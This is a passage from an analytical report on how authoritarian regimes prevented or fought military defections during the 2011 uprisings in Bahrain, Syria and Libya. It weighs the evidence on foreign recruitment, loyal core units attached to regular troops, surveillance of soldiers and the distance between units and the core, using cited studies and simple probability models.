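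Over the next weeks, the National Security Agency detained 179 people on warrants from the military prosecutor, usually with armed police guarding the building. National Guard soldiers arrested 103 people for breaking a curfew. Several people were killed at checkpoints, particularly those of the Defence Force. The government lifted the emergency in June.

The role of the Gulf troops is less clear. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported Bassiouni as saying that his commission had found no evidence of abuses by the Saudi and Emirati soldiers. This is consistent with the soldiers having stayed away from the crowds, but it doesn't establish where they were.

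### Did anything stop a defection?

Albrecht says in the American University in Cairo's account of his research that Bahrain's military had no defections at all. This does not rule out isolated departures from the police.

Two later episodes complicate this record. Soon after the uprising, newly hired Pakistani soldiers came close to mutiny when they organised to demand better wages. Commanders rounded them up and sent more than 400 back to Pakistan, according to Lutfi. By 2014 a police lieutenant, Mohammed Isa al-Binali, had joined the jihadist group Islamic State and was urging other members of the security forces to follow him. ADHRB mentions several such cases. Excluding Shia did not protect against these defections, because Islamic State recruited Sunnis.

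Bahrain had so few other units that it is hard to assess whether fewer individuals left them or whether whole units stopped changing sides. Individuals did not leave in significant numbers, and no unit joined the protesters. The regime survived, although political deadlock and sporadic protests continued.

A loyal core halts a cascade of defections when some soldiers leave, the core responds, and the departures then slow. That process never began in Bahrain. The country is good evidence that a ruler can prevent defection by choosing who serves in his forces, but almost no evidence of what a loyal core could do once defection is under way.

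Even the effect of the army's composition on its loyalty is an inference, because the policy had left too few Shia soldiers to compare with Sunni soldiers who received the same orders. The policy also gave Shia another reason to protest, which may have made the crowds larger. The commission lists the continued hiring of foreigners for the security apparatus among the opposition's complaints before 2011.

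### Four explanations for the obedience

Neither the Gulf intervention nor the new Pakistani recruits can explain why Bahraini soldiers obeyed orders in February. The soldiers shot at marchers on 18 February, almost a month before the Gulf troops arrived. The Pakistani recruitment drive began in March and ran for about two months, so most of those men probably reached Bahrain after security forces had cleared the roundabout.

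However, soldiers may have expected Saudi help before it came. Albrecht and Ohl cite a Saudi government statement from 20 February titled "Kingdom Stands by Bahrain". A soldier who believed that a powerful neighbour would rescue the king had less reason to side with the opposition. But the force that arrived was small compared with Bahrain's 12,000-strong Defence Force, and Bahrainis led the clearing. The intervention probably did more to encourage the government to act and reassure its supporters that it would win than to make soldiers obey.

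Foreign recruits already in service are a better candidate. Al-Shehabi argues that foreign forces are less likely to identify with local people or defect, if they are paid enough. Language was also a barrier, because protesters who want soldiers to change sides have to talk to them, and many South Asian recruits spoke only elementary Arabic. A former resident told Al Jazeera that demonstrators had started answering the police in Urdu.

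But foreigners did not always use force willingly. Dorothy Ohl, who interviewed Bahrainis about the crackdown, heard that some Pakistani guards sympathised with prisoners and would not torture them unless a Bahraini supervisor was in the room. Some detainees said that Yemeni guards helped them avoid torture. ADHRB, which summarises her findings, adds that Bahraini officers had to make sure that foreign recruits used enough force against demonstrators. If so, the regime's use of foreigners depended on the loyalty of its Sunni citizens.

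Sunni citizens had complaints too. Many had supported calls for political reform in the 1990s, and Sunnis often said that naturalised foreigners took security jobs and moved into their neighbourhoods. Alsaadi's interviewees described a fear of Shia rule, which would explain why such people still backed the monarchy. The Defence Force also encouraged hostility by publishing a religious pamphlet that called several Shia practices heresy and declared that people who persisted in some of them deserved death. Some recruits from Syria told Ohl's interviewees, or others around them, that fighting Shia in Bahrain was equivalent to fighting Assad, so sectarian feeling may have motivated foreigners as well as citizens.

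Albrecht puts more weight on how the regime ran its army. Commanders held repeated meetings with officers, where they reaffirmed one another's loyalty and could watch for signs of doubt. Would-be defectors also had nowhere to go, since Bahrain is a small island whose nearest neighbour backed the king. According to ADHRB's summary of Ohl's research, an average of twelve military intelligence agents watched each Defence Force unit, with authority to imprison and torture officers they suspected of dissent. The regime also pressured Bahraini soldiers through their families.

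This surveillance is evidence against the view that composition alone kept the army loyal. A government certain of its Sunni soldiers would have little need for twelve agents per unit. But the agents had an easy job, because the army had almost no members of the protesting community. The Bahraini case cannot show whether the same system would have kept an army that was 70 percent Shia loyal.

Albrecht compares Bahrain with Yemen, where the army was also fairly homogeneous but whole units defected because of a power struggle that had started before the uprising. Recruiting from one community can keep soldiers from siding with a community they do not belong to, but it can't prevent a quarrel among the ruler's own allies. The army's composition therefore best explains why Bahrain had no mass refusal by Shia soldiers, while surveillance and the lack of a refuge probably helped keep discontented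 Sunnis obedient. The foreign recruits mattered mostly because they supplied the manpower.

### What foreign recruits do to other armies

Bahrain is an extreme case, but recruiting foreigners is common. Grasmeder writes in War on the Rocks that she has examined more than 230 cases of legionnaire recruitment over 200 years. Her data cover only overt policies that lasted at least six months and brought in at least 100 recruits. She left out policies that recruited only foreigners of the same ethnicity, such as Israel's enlistment of foreign-born Jews. Two statistical studies use these data to examine what happens to armies that take in foreigners.

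Escribà-Folch and colleagues study mutinies around the world from 1948 to 2015. They expect foreign recruits to have two opposite effects on mutinies. When a government starts to recruit abroad, local soldiers may fear for their pay, promotions and jobs, and protest. Once the foreigners have joined, the government can give them the most dangerous or distasteful work, such as fighting insurgents, so local soldiers have less reason to mutiny over it.

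Foreign recruits in Uganda were both resented and useful to the regime. After Idi Amin seized power in 1971, he recruited heavily from Sudan and Zaire, and by one account non-Ugandans came to make up three-quarters of the army. Soldiers from the Acholi and Langi groups, whom Amin was pushing aside and killing, mutinied that same year. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch recount that when other officers attempted a coup in 1974 and captured the capital, units under foreign commanders stayed loyal and helped defeat them.

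The mutiny study covers 8,087 country-years (one country in one year), and at least one mutiny took place in 276 of them, or about 3.4 percent. Starting a foreign recruitment policy is associated with roughly double the yearly risk of mutiny, an increase of 3.3 to 4.4 percentage points depending on which other factors the model includes.

The result for wars points the other way:

| Event | Change in mutiny risk without legionnaires | Change with legionnaires |
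|---|---|---|
| Conflict within the state | +2.8 points | +0.5 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Conflict with another state | +1.1 points | −0.6 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Mass protest | +2.5 points | +2.5 points, not distinguishable from zero |

Armed conflict is associated with more mutinies only in states without foreign recruits. For protests, which are closest to Bahrain's situation, the size of the effect does not differ between states with and without foreign recruits. Escribà-Folch and colleagues urge caution about this result because few countries in the data had both foreign recruits and mass protests.

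The finding about new recruitment is also fragile. A policy began in only 43 country-years, so the finding probably depends on a handful of mutinies, and by the study's own account a few more cases could change it. A government may also hire foreigners because it already expects trouble in the ranks, in which case the hiring would not have caused the mutiny. The data show only whether a state had a policy, not how many foreigners served or whether they had their own units, so a state with a hundred foreign technicians can be counted the same as one whose army is half foreign.

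The study links mutiny to starting to hire foreigners, but Bahrain had employed them since 1923 and was expanding an old policy in 2011. The soldiers who later protested over wages were foreigners, whereas the theory focuses on aggrieved locals and largely leaves out grievances among foreign recruits.

Mehrl and Escribà-Folch examine coups and uprisings in autocracies between 1946 and 2010. In their fullest model, the odds of a coup attempt in a given year are about half as high where foreigners serve (*e*^−0.672 ≈ 0.51), and the odds that a mass uprising begins are about 55 percent lower (*e*^−0.797 ≈ 0.45). The coup result is significant in all three of their models. Without control variables, however, the odds of an uprising are only about 36 percent lower, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

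Foreign recruits may deter some uprisings, but Bahrain's experience suggests that they don't prevent all of them. Its forces had included foreigners for nearly ninety years, and the country still had serious unrest in the mid-1990s and a mass uprising in 2011.

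## Attaching loyal detachments to regular units: Syria, 2011 to 2013

Bahrain's rulers could rely on their soldiers in 2011 because they had kept most of the people they distrusted out of the army. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, did not have that option because Syria conscripted its young men, most of whom were Sunni. When protests spread in March 2011, the army was full of soldiers from the same community as most of the protesters. Assad had a loyal core, but it was too small to put down a national uprising alone, so his commanders sent parts of it to fight alongside regular troops and keep watch on them.

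### A conscript army with an Alawite core

According to *The Syrian Army* (Holliday 2013), the army had about 220,000 personnel in 2011, mostly conscripts. Most of its divisions existed to stop an Israeli invasion. Its core was the Republican Guard, the Fourth Armoured Division and the special forces. The Guard's main bases lay around the presidential palace and above the northern suburbs of Damascus, while the Fourth Division controlled the approaches from the south. Maher al-Assad, the president's brother, officially commanded one brigade of the Fourth Division, but many people believed he ran all of it. The special forces were light infantry, elite only compared with the regular armoured and mechanised brigades.

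Press accounts put the Guard and the Fourth Division at about 10,000 men each. Holliday's *The Assad Regime* (2013), a study of the war's first two years, adds up the official strengths of their brigades and regiments and gives a combined total of about 26,000. By either estimate, they made up roughly a tenth of the army.

Holliday also estimated how many troops Assad could actually use against the uprising:

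| Force | Usable troops | Alawite share |
|---|---|---|
| Republican Guard and Fourth Division | 26,000 | almost all of the Guard, about 80% of the Fourth Division |
| Special forces | 12,000 | nearly all officers, perhaps half the soldiers |
| Trusted parts of the regular divisions | 27,000 | no estimate |
| Total | 65,000 | |

Opposition sources usually said that a third of the army, or about 73,000 men, was fighting them, so he put the number at 65,000 to 75,000.

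Much of this estimate is guesswork. For the special forces, Holliday assumed that each of twelve regiments could field two-thirds of its 1,500 men. For the regular divisions, he looked at which brigades had moved far from their bases and concluded that each division could deploy the equivalent of one brigade. He therefore counted brigades that stayed at home as unusable, though some may have stayed for other reasons. Kozak (2015), in *The Regime's Military Capabilities*, attributes the concentration of regular units around Deraa and Damascus partly to the old plan for a war with Israel. The estimate is therefore a better guide to how many troops Assad used than to how many would have obeyed him.

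The figures for the Alawite share of these units are no more reliable. The one for the Fourth Division comes from former officers, and the one for the special forces comes from Muslim Brotherhood reports on the uprising of the early 1980s. In *For Money or Liberty?*, Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler (2015) give a figure of nearly 80 percent for such elite units, but it covers only officers. They also mention a Sunni deserter who had served in the Fourth Division yet described it as completely Alawite.

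### From Deraa to Homs

Assad's father, Hafez, had used mixed forces against the Muslim Brotherhood. The Brotherhood hoped to make the regime send the regular army against the population, because it expected the loyalty of the army's Sunni majority to break. In 1980 Hafez sent a trusted regular division to Aleppo and special forces to Hama. He reinforced both with detachments from the Defence Companies, a largely Alawite force under his brother Rifaat. The detachments could intervene quickly if other soldiers changed sides. Before the assault on Hama in 1982, the regime removed every soldier who came from the city.

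Bashar al-Assad began in much the same way. In April 2011 parts of three special forces regiments, joined by two regular brigades, led the assault on Deraa, the southern town where the protests had started. One brigade was based nearby, but the other came from almost 150 kilometres away, and Holliday thinks the regime chose it for its capability and political reliability. Interviews by Human Rights Watch indicate that a regular brigade took its orders in Deraa from the commander of a special forces regiment.

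Commanders also mixed core and regular troops in much smaller groups. According to one defector, a company from the Fourth Division would join two companies from a regular unit to form a new battalion, usually under the division's flag and led by the core company's commander.

Images that the US State Department released in early 2012 fit this account. Units from four divisions reportedly took part in an attack on Zabadani, near Damascus, but the images show only about forty armoured vehicles, roughly one battalion's worth. The regime had evidently sent only a small part of each division.

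The regime relied almost entirely on its core units to suppress the worst unrest. At least six special forces regiments, parts of the Fourth Division and at least two Guard battalions took part in the siege of Homs in February 2012. They shelled opposition districts for about a month before one of the Fourth Division's regiments led the assault on the rebel stronghold of Baba Amr.

Meanwhile, much of the regular army hardly moved. Of the fourteen regular brigades in the corps that faced Israel and Jordan, ten stayed close to their bases and four sent detachments to nearby areas. Defectors said that tens of thousands of soldiers were confined to barracks from early 2012. An opposition leader in Damascus said that commanders often locked conscripts in during security alerts and kept Sunni officers away from combat. In April 2013 an army commander in the capital said that he and his mostly Sunni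 soldiers did not trust each other.

*Syria's Republican Guard* (Waters 2018) describes how the regime split the Guard into battalions and companies and attached them to regular units or sent them to the front on their own. Most of this dispersal across the country came after the operation in Deraa. The Guard stayed in and around Damascus for much of 2011 and 2012, so the special forces and the Fourth Division probably did most of the early supervision elsewhere.

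### How a detachment could change a soldier's choice

A conscript who serves beside core troops has to assume they are watching him. They may notice if he fires over the heads of a crowd or starts asking which roads are open. Without them, he might only have to deceive an officer who shares his doubts.

A soldier thinking of disobeying or defecting also has to consider what the loyal detachments would do to him. Executions for disobedience had begun by April 2011, and Holliday reports that core troops and members of the intelligence services shot or imprisoned many soldiers who refused orders or tried to defect. One defector saw ten soldiers from the Fourth Division executed, so belonging to the core was no protection. These accounts make the threat credible, but they don't separate punishment by attached detachments from punishment by the four intelligence agencies that also watched the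 army.

Soldiers who want to leave together have a further problem, which is that any of them might inform on the others. Suppose everyone who hears of a plan has the same probability *r* of reporting it, and that they decide independently. If *n* people hear of it, the plan stays secret with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table shows the results for two invented values of *r*:

| People who hear of the plan | Stays secret if *r* is 1% | Stays secret if *r* is 5% |
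|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 15 | 86% | 46% |
| 70, about a company | 49% | 3% |

If the risk that each person told of a planned defection will report it rises from 1 to 5 percent, this makes little difference to a soldier who confides in one friend, and none to a soldier who tells nobody. But it almost rules out a plan that needs the agreement of a whole company. Attached core troops could raise this risk by listening themselves and by giving informers someone to report to. An army supervised this way could therefore keep losing individual soldiers while hardly ever losing whole units.

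Some deserters' accounts fit this picture. Ohl and colleagues interviewed about 90 former military personnel, mostly Sunnis who had deserted between late 2011 and early 2013. One deserter had told fifteen fellow Sunni soldiers that he planned to leave, but only one went with him. The others mentioned the danger or expected to be discharged soon. The regime offered money for information about potential deserters, and its sectarian propaganda encouraged soldiers to suspect one another.

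But core detachments did not create all of this mistrust. Almost 80 percent of the interviewees said that in March 2011, before the first assault on Deraa, they had not trusted their immediate superior. Most had trusted their peers more, and 74 percent said that other members of their unit had been close friends, so a soldier could have friends to confide in and still doubt that his officers would let them all leave.

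Core troops may also have kept regular soldiers obedient by sparing them the worst work. Holliday points out that the special forces carried out the most brutal repression, while regular armoured units supplied checkpoints, cordons and heavy fire. This limited the regulars' contact with the population. A tank crew at a roadblock receives fewer orders to shoot at people it can see, so it has fewer occasions to refuse. A detachment used this way would prevent defection without intimidating the regulars, much as foreign recruits in other armies can reduce mutiny by taking on distasteful jobs.

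Supervision in the unit did not reach soldiers at home. One special forces conscript bribed an officer for five days' leave and deserted with the help of friends. Another soldier paid 50,000 Syrian pounds for a posting to Hama instead of Deraa, because his cousin in the rebel Free Syrian Army had told him that people in Hama could help him. The army restricted leave and normally posted soldiers away from their home towns to prevent such escapes, but its officers sold exceptions. Corruption therefore weakened the control the core was supposed to provide and helped soldiers leave one at a time.

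### Individuals left, but units stayed

The core stayed largely loyal. Its best-known defector was Manaf Tlass, a Sunni general in the Republican Guard and a friend of Assad, who left in July 2012. The regime had already relieved him of command and put him under house arrest, so he couldn't take a brigade with him. The special forces lost soldiers fairly steadily, probably because more of their soldiers were Sunni, but no core formation changed sides.

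The regime failed to stop individuals from leaving. By mid-2012, estimates of the number of defectors ranged from 50,000 to 100,000. Mustafa Sheikh, a leading defector, gave the lowest in April, and a former air force intelligence officer citing internal figures gave the highest in July. Turkish intelligence put the number at 60,000. Rebels had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but even Sheikh's figure equals more than a fifth of the original army.

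Most of these people were probably deserters rather than defectors in the strict sense. Ohl and colleagues say desertion became a mass phenomenon among ordinary soldiers and junior officers in 2012, while far fewer formally joined the opposition. Roughly half of their interviewees later fought for the rebels, some partly because they needed food or money. That share may not hold for deserters in general, because the researchers interviewed people in Turkey and Jordan and could not draw a random sample.

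Between June 2011 and March 2013, at least 70 high-ranking officers announced that they had defected, mostly on social media. Many had held staff jobs in logistics and infrastructure, so their departure embarrassed the regime more than it weakened its combat units.

Whole units almost never changed sides. Holliday found no significant defection of an entire manoeuvre unit, a brigade or regiment that does the main fighting. Ohl and colleagues found no mutinies either. According to Khaddour's *Strength in Weakness* (2016), all but one of the army's divisions were intact by early 2016. The exception was the Seventeenth Division in Raqqa, which the jihadist group Islamic State had defeated in 2014.

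The regime also survived these years, though it lost much of the country and came to depend heavily on foreign help. Of the four outcomes, the regime clearly failed only on individual departures. According to Kozak, the army shrank from about 300,000 troops before the war to between 150,000 and 175,000 in 2014, a drop that includes combat losses.

### How much credit the detachments deserve

Waters writes that splitting up the Guard and attaching it to regular units "helped prevent defections and disloyalty" in the army. The claim appears in the summary of his report, which aims to reconstruct the Guard's structure from public Facebook posts by its commanders and fighters and from pages about their units. Much of the information on individual battalions came from announcements of soldiers' deaths.

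Such posts are good evidence that a battalion was in a particular town in a particular month, but not of what the conscripts beside it would have done without it. The people running a loyalist page are also unlikely to report that Guardsmen shot a man who tried to leave. Waters's source for the attachments themselves is the Institute for the Study of War, the American research group that published Kozak's analysis. Kozak confirms that small Guard contingents reinforced regular units, but he doesn't say that they prevented defection. He suggests that the army needed leaders close to the fighting in remote places, possibly because conscripts' morale was low.

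A year later, Waters made the claim more strongly in *The Lion and The Eagle* (2019), saying that attaching Guard, Fourth Division and special forces units prevented defections through executions in the field and detention. But his account of this period draws largely on earlier studies, including Holliday's, so the two reports add little independent evidence about why soldiers stayed.

The timing also counts against a large role for the Guard. Most of the deserters Ohl and colleagues interviewed had left by early 2013, and until then the Guard was mostly near the capital. Four of the five Guard deployments that Waters lists for 2012 were in or around Damascus. He warns that the list is incomplete, and two more Guard battalions fought in Homs that year. Even so, a force concentrated around one city could not have supervised an army spread across the country.

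The Fourth Division and the special forces are more plausible supervisors, but the regime chose which regular units fought beside them, and it preferred units it already trusted. If a reliable brigade served with special forces in Deraa and stayed loyal, it might have done the same without them. Testing the effect of a detachment would require comparing two units of equally doubtful loyalty in similar fighting, one with core troops attached and one without, and nobody has found such a pair.

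The ten brigades that stayed near their bases in the south had no core troops beside them and did not change sides either, so attachment can't have been necessary to hold every unit together. Their soldiers received fewer orders that they might refuse and had fewer chances to meet protesters or rebels. The intelligence agencies also watched them, and Holliday reports that by late 2012 the regime had imprisoned more than 1,500 Sunni officers whom it thought likely to defect. He gives the agencies much of the credit for preventing any commander from defecting with a major unit. They reported directly to Assad, who could remove an officer at the first sign of doubt, as he did with Tlass.

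Khaddour argues instead that the army could survive losing many people from its formal structure because it had never relied much on that structure. He estimates that up to 3,000 officers, mostly Sunni, defected in 2011, but says this did little damage to the army's cohesion or operations. Promotion had long depended on connections. One colonel in a mapping unit lacked even elementary map-making skills, yet rose to brigadier general and commanded a brigade in Deraa in 2012.

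Orders increasingly passed through a second chain of command of trusted people with family, sectarian or business ties to the regime. The regime could bypass an officer who objected to the crackdown, so he had less power to stop an operation by leaving. This would help explain why so many departures did not paralyse the army, but not why the officers who left hardly ever took their units with them.

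The army's territorial organisation may help explain why officers did not defect. Since 1984 each division had been responsible for a particular sector, with its own bases, depots and military housing. Division commanders ran these sectors almost as private estates, and Khaddour argues that officers stayed because their careers and home lives were tied to their sectors. A commander who changed sides would have had to give up his sector or defend it against the air force.

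As evidence, he compares Deraa, where two long-established divisions held out under a long siege, with Mastouma in Idlib province. The regime had assembled a base at Mastouma in 2012 from parts of several divisions, and the troops withdrew within a month of coming under siege in 2015. The contrast is suggestive, but it concerns how well units held their ground, and a unit can retreat without wanting to join the enemy. The units also faced different opponents, and the two places differed in importance to the regime.

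Individual desertion may itself have made unit defection less likely. The soldiers most eager to leave were also the most likely to persuade others, and many of them had gone by the end of 2012. An opposition leader in Damascus, cited by Holliday, said that anyone who wanted to defect had by then either done so or been shot trying. In terms of the threshold model, the soldiers with the lowest thresholds had left without triggering a collapse, and those who remained were harder to persuade.

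Attached detachments probably helped keep mixed units obedient during operations, as part of a much larger system of selection, confinement and surveillance. There is good evidence that the regime used them, but the evidence for how many defections they prevented is weak and comes mostly from people who escaped. The best witnesses would be soldiers who wanted to leave but stayed because a Fourth Division company was camped beside them, but Ohl and colleagues interviewed only former personnel.

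### What the method cost

Because Assad used only trusted troops, he had far too few. Quinlivan's yardstick is 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents, or 450,000 for Syria's population of about 22.5 million. The middle of Holliday's range, 70,000, comes to about 3 per 1,000. Police, intelligence staff and militias added to this, but Kozak cites a March 2014 estimate by the military analyst David Kilcullen that the regime still had less than half the troops it needed relative to the population.

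Throughout 2011, government forces cleared one centre of unrest after another but rarely stayed. In early 2012, they instead left a large garrison in Homs. Clashes in Homs province fell from 43 in February to 15 in March, though they rose again over the summer. But the troops in Homs were not available elsewhere. In Aleppo province, clashes rose from 10 in February to 255 in September. When troops from Aleppo city tried to attack rebels in the countryside that July, the rebels stopped them, counterattacked and went on to take most of the city.

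Guard units also kept going back to the same places. Waters lists deployments to Daraya, a suburb of Damascus, in December 2012, March 2013 and August 2016. Guard troops were in Wadi Barada, a valley near the capital, in 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2017.

The regime made up for the shortage with firepower. Shelling a town from a distance put fewer soldiers at risk and gave them fewer chances to defect. But it also drove out civilians, which helped spread the uprising. Some who fled Homs for the suburbs of Damascus revived the protests there. One resident said his neighbours had demonstrated two or three times a week before the refugees arrived, and every day afterwards.

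The core suffered heavy casualties because Assad relied on it. In a leaked video from Homs, a Republican Guard general apologised to his men for cancelling their leave. The government stopped publishing its losses in mid-2012, after reporting more than 2,300 dead. By the end of November, opposition estimates ran as high as 7,000 killed and 30,000 wounded. If those estimates are roughly right, the casualties equalled about half of the troops Assad could use, although some of the wounded will have returned to duty and some of the dead may have belonged to other forces.

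After the heavy losses in Baba Amr, the regime increasingly used militias as infantry and kept the army behind them with tanks and artillery. Khaddour says this protected the army from exhaustion. But the militias also competed with the army for recruits, who often preferred them because they paid about two-thirds more and usually let men stay near home. Many militia commanders also made money from looting and extortion, and the regime had trouble controlling them.

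Dispersal damaged the Guard as an organisation too. Before the war most of the Guard, a force meant to stop a coup, was concentrated around Damascus. From 2013 the 104th Brigade had battalions fighting both near the capital and in Deir ez-Zor, in the far east of the country. The regime formed new Guard units and absorbed others, but Waters concludes that the Guard remained divided throughout the war. By 2018 many of its battalions seemed to operate independently of the brigades they had belonged to in 2011.

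## Using the core to fight units that defect: Libya and Yemen, 2011

Supervision like that of Assad's detachments is useful only while a unit is still in the army. Once a whole unit has joined the opposition, the ruler has to fight it or let it go. Regular units may decide not to defect if they expect the core to attack and defeat them. In 2011, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen both had strong loyal forces commanded by their sons, but they still lost large parts of their armies.

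### When the threat is credible

A unit thinking of defecting has to guess whether the core would reach it before it has found allies and prepared its defences, and whether the core would then win. Call the first probability *r* and the second *w*, so that the chance of defeat is *rw*. Suppose the soldiers gain *g* if they get away with defecting and lose *c* if the core defeats them. They defect if (1 − *rw*)*g* > *rwc*, or *rw* < *g*/(*g* + *c*).

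Distance and the core's speed largely determine *r*, while *w* depends on relative strength. Outside protection can reduce both, since foreign aircraft can destroy a column on the road or break up its attack. The table uses invented numbers and assumes *g* and *c* are equal, so a unit defects if its chance of defeat is below 0.5.

| Unit | *r* | *w* | Chance of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small garrison near the core | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
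| Small garrison far from the core | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Large rival division near the core | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Small garrison under foreign air cover | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Only the garrison near the core stays. If defeat is three times as bad as success is good, the cut-off falls to 0.25, and the distant garrison and the rival division stay too. A ruler therefore has a reason to treat captured defectors brutally, but even this would not stop the garrison under air cover from defecting.

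Defecting is also less dangerous for a unit when others defect too. If the core can attack only one town at a time, the first unit to defect is in serious danger, but once ten have defected, each can hope that the core will attack one of the others. The ruler therefore has to win early to stop a cascade of defections, but he can't send the whole core because some of it has to guard him.

A core that is fighting defectors has failed to deter those soldiers. Evidence that it deters others must come from units that saw what happened to the defectors and stayed loyal.

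### Gaddafi's two armies

Gaddafi took power in a military coup in 1969 and did not trust the army afterwards. *The Battle for Libya* (Pelham 2011) describes how Gaddafi sent the army into Chad after coup attempts in the 1970s and abandoned thousands of soldiers there when it was routed. He purged it again in 1993, after generals from the Warfalla tribe botched a coup. From then on he relied on paramilitary brigades, and his sons led the most powerful of them. A veteran of the Chad war complained that Gaddafi had stopped supplying the army with arms and spare parts for its tanks.

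By 2011 Libya's army had an estimated 25,000 ground troops and 25,000 reserves, according to the International Crisis Group's *Popular Protest in North Africa and the Middle East (V)* (2011). It lacked a serious corps of middle-ranking officers, and some described it as more of a military club than a fighting force. The special security forces were much stronger. Gaddafi's family and tribe dominated these forces, along with allied tribes such as the Magarha, and Crisis Group expected the forces to defend him to the end.

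Silverman estimates that these elite units had about 10,000 men. The best known was the 32nd Brigade, often called the Khamis Brigade after its commander, one of Gaddafi's younger sons. According to Bell and Witter's *The Libyan Revolution* (2011), it was the main paramilitary force the regime used against rebels in western Libya. Another son, Mutassim, reportedly commanded the 9th Brigade, which fought in the east.

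The core was therefore much better prepared to fight than any regular unit it might have to punish. But it had only 10,000 men in a country of six million people. That is fewer than 2 per 1,000 inhabitants, a twelfth of Quinlivan's yardstick of 20.

*Anarchy's anatomy* (De Vore and Stähli, 2018) calls this arrangement a two-tiered security system, in which small stacked units protect the regime from internal enemies and a larger regular army deters foreign ones. It argues that this system makes civil war more likely. The stacked units can prevent a coup that might otherwise remove the ruler quickly, but they are too few to suppress widespread dissent. The regular army breaks up when it has to use force against the people it recruits from.

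### Defection in the east

Protests began in Benghazi, the main city of eastern Libya, on 15 February 2011. The regime had taken strict precautions in the west, around Tripoli and Bani Walid, but Libyan analysts told Crisis Group that it did not foresee what would happen in Benghazi. Security forces there began to use lethal force on 17 February. Three days later a suicide bomber drove into the Katiba, the fortress that dominated the city, and rebels overran its garrison within hours (Worth 2011). Gaddafi lost Benghazi even though the garrison was loyal to him.

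Gaddafi sent Abdul Fattah Younis, his interior minister and a veteran of the 1969 coup, to crush the revolt. Younis's loyalty seemed impeccable, according to Fanack's *Libya the 2011 uprising*, but he defected on 22 February and later commanded the rebel forces. The Sa'iqa, a special forces unit he led, was among the first to change sides, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The unit was supposed to deter defection in the east, but by changing sides it helped make defection safer.

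Demonstrations spread to Derna, Tobruk and al-Bayda, and soldiers and police in the region either fled or joined them. Officers also defected from Gaddafi's security brigade in the eastern town of al-Marj, according to Chatham House. This suggests a unit's location could matter more than whether the regime had created it as a security force. The officers in al-Marj had rebels all around them, and the nearest large loyal force was hundreds of kilometres away.

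The local forces had also made their own position worse by shooting at protesters. A Libyan diplomat who joined the protests said that al-Bayda had 300 demonstrators on the day guards killed two of them, that more than 5,000 people came to the funeral, and that the crowd exceeded 50,000 after fifteen more deaths. His round figures may be unreliable, but Crisis Group also thinks the violence may have brought more people into the streets. Nearby soldiers had little reason to fear the core units, which had shot at the crowds but could not disperse them.

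### Towns near Tripoli

The regime did much better around the capital. It put tanks on the roads into Tripoli, and its security forces frightened many residents out of protesting. Demonstrations there stayed fairly small, although residents shared many of the easterners' complaints.

News reports on 23 February listed Zawiyah, about 50 kilometres west of Tripoli, among several western towns that Gaddafi had lost. His forces had retaken it by 10 March, only a couple of weeks later. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Libyan Revolution Part I* (2011) treats the crackdowns in Tripoli and Zawiyah as part of the same effort to contain the revolt in the west.

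Rebels took Misrata, about 200 kilometres east of Tripoli, in late February, and the regime never recaptured it. On 6 March loyalist tanks attacked up two main streets towards the centre. The defenders were short of weapons but knew the streets. By Bell and Witter's count, the regime committed about 11,350 troops in seventeen battalions during the siege, including many of its best paramilitary formations. That is about 57 soldiers per 1,000 residents in a city of 200,000, nearly three times Quinlivan's yardstick.

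The siege of Misrata is weaker evidence about deterring soldiers from defecting, because few of the city's fighters had been soldiers. According to Good Authority, they began as small, lightly armed groups that grew whenever weapons arrived from Benghazi or they overran an army position. Punishing armed townspeople might or might not have deterred wavering army officers elsewhere.

The best-known claim of disloyalty in the 32nd Brigade also comes from the siege. In March Reuters reported that 32 of its soldiers, including a general, had joined the rebels as the brigade advanced on Misrata. Reuters called this a mutiny, but as this report uses the terms it would be a defection. The only source was Mohammed, a rebel in the city, who had an obvious reason to encourage his own side. Even if he was right, 32 men were about 0.3 percent of a 10,000-strong core. Losing a general would have been more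 serious, but the claim doesn't show that the brigade was breaking up.

Distance clearly affected what happened before foreign aircraft arrived, though it was not the only influence:

| Place | Approximate distance from Tripoli | Situation by 19 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tripoli | – | Under regime control; protests fairly small |
| Zawiyah | 50 km | Lost in February, retaken by 10 March |
| Misrata | 200 km | Lost in February, under siege |
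| Brega | 800 km | Lost in February, retaken on 15 March |
| Benghazi | 1,000 km by road | Lost on 20 February, under threat of recapture |

The Nafusa Mountains begin less than 100 kilometres south of Tripoli, yet many towns there joined the uprising in February and fought off loyalist attacks for months. Mountain roads probably made *r* and *w* lower than the distance alone would suggest.

Political attitudes also differed between east and west. Benghazi had been the old monarchy's seat of power, and many easterners believed that Gaddafi deliberately neglected their region. Soldiers stationed there may have been more willing to leave, however far away the 32nd Brigade was. The regime had also prepared for unrest in the west. A fair test of whether distance mattered would need a hostile region close to the core and a friendly one far away. Misrata and the Nafusa towns roughly fit the first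 description, and the regime failed to subdue either.

### The advance on Benghazi and the air campaign

Gaddafi's forces retook Brega, an oil town on the road to Benghazi, on 15 March. By 19 March they were threatening Benghazi, nearly four weeks after its garrison had fallen. The rebels had used the time to set up a National Transitional Council, which first met officially in the city on 5 March.

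On 19 March a coalition including the United States began air and sea operations under a UN resolution, and NATO later took command. Rebels quoted by Jadaliyya said the early strikes had stopped Gaddafi's forces from overrunning them in the east, and Crisis Group agreed that the intervention had saved them from immediate defeat.

The fighting over the next two weeks suggested that the loyal forces were still the stronger side on the ground when the aircraft were absent. With air support, the rebels retook Ajdabiya on 26 March and then drove west with little or no fighting until they were 80 kilometres from Sirte, Gaddafi's home town. Loyalist artillery then forced them back more than 240 kilometres. Bell and Witter attribute these swings partly to the rebels having air support at first and lacking it later.

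After that, the eastern front hardly moved until July. In Misrata, air strikes kept the regime from massing the troops and heavy weapons it needed for sustained attacks, while ships from Benghazi supplied the defenders. The regime announced in April that it would leave the fighting there to nearby tribes, and by mid-May its forces had withdrawn from the area. In August, rebels from the Nafusa Mountains, who coordinated their offensive with NATO, captured Zawiyah and then entered Tripoli on the 20th.

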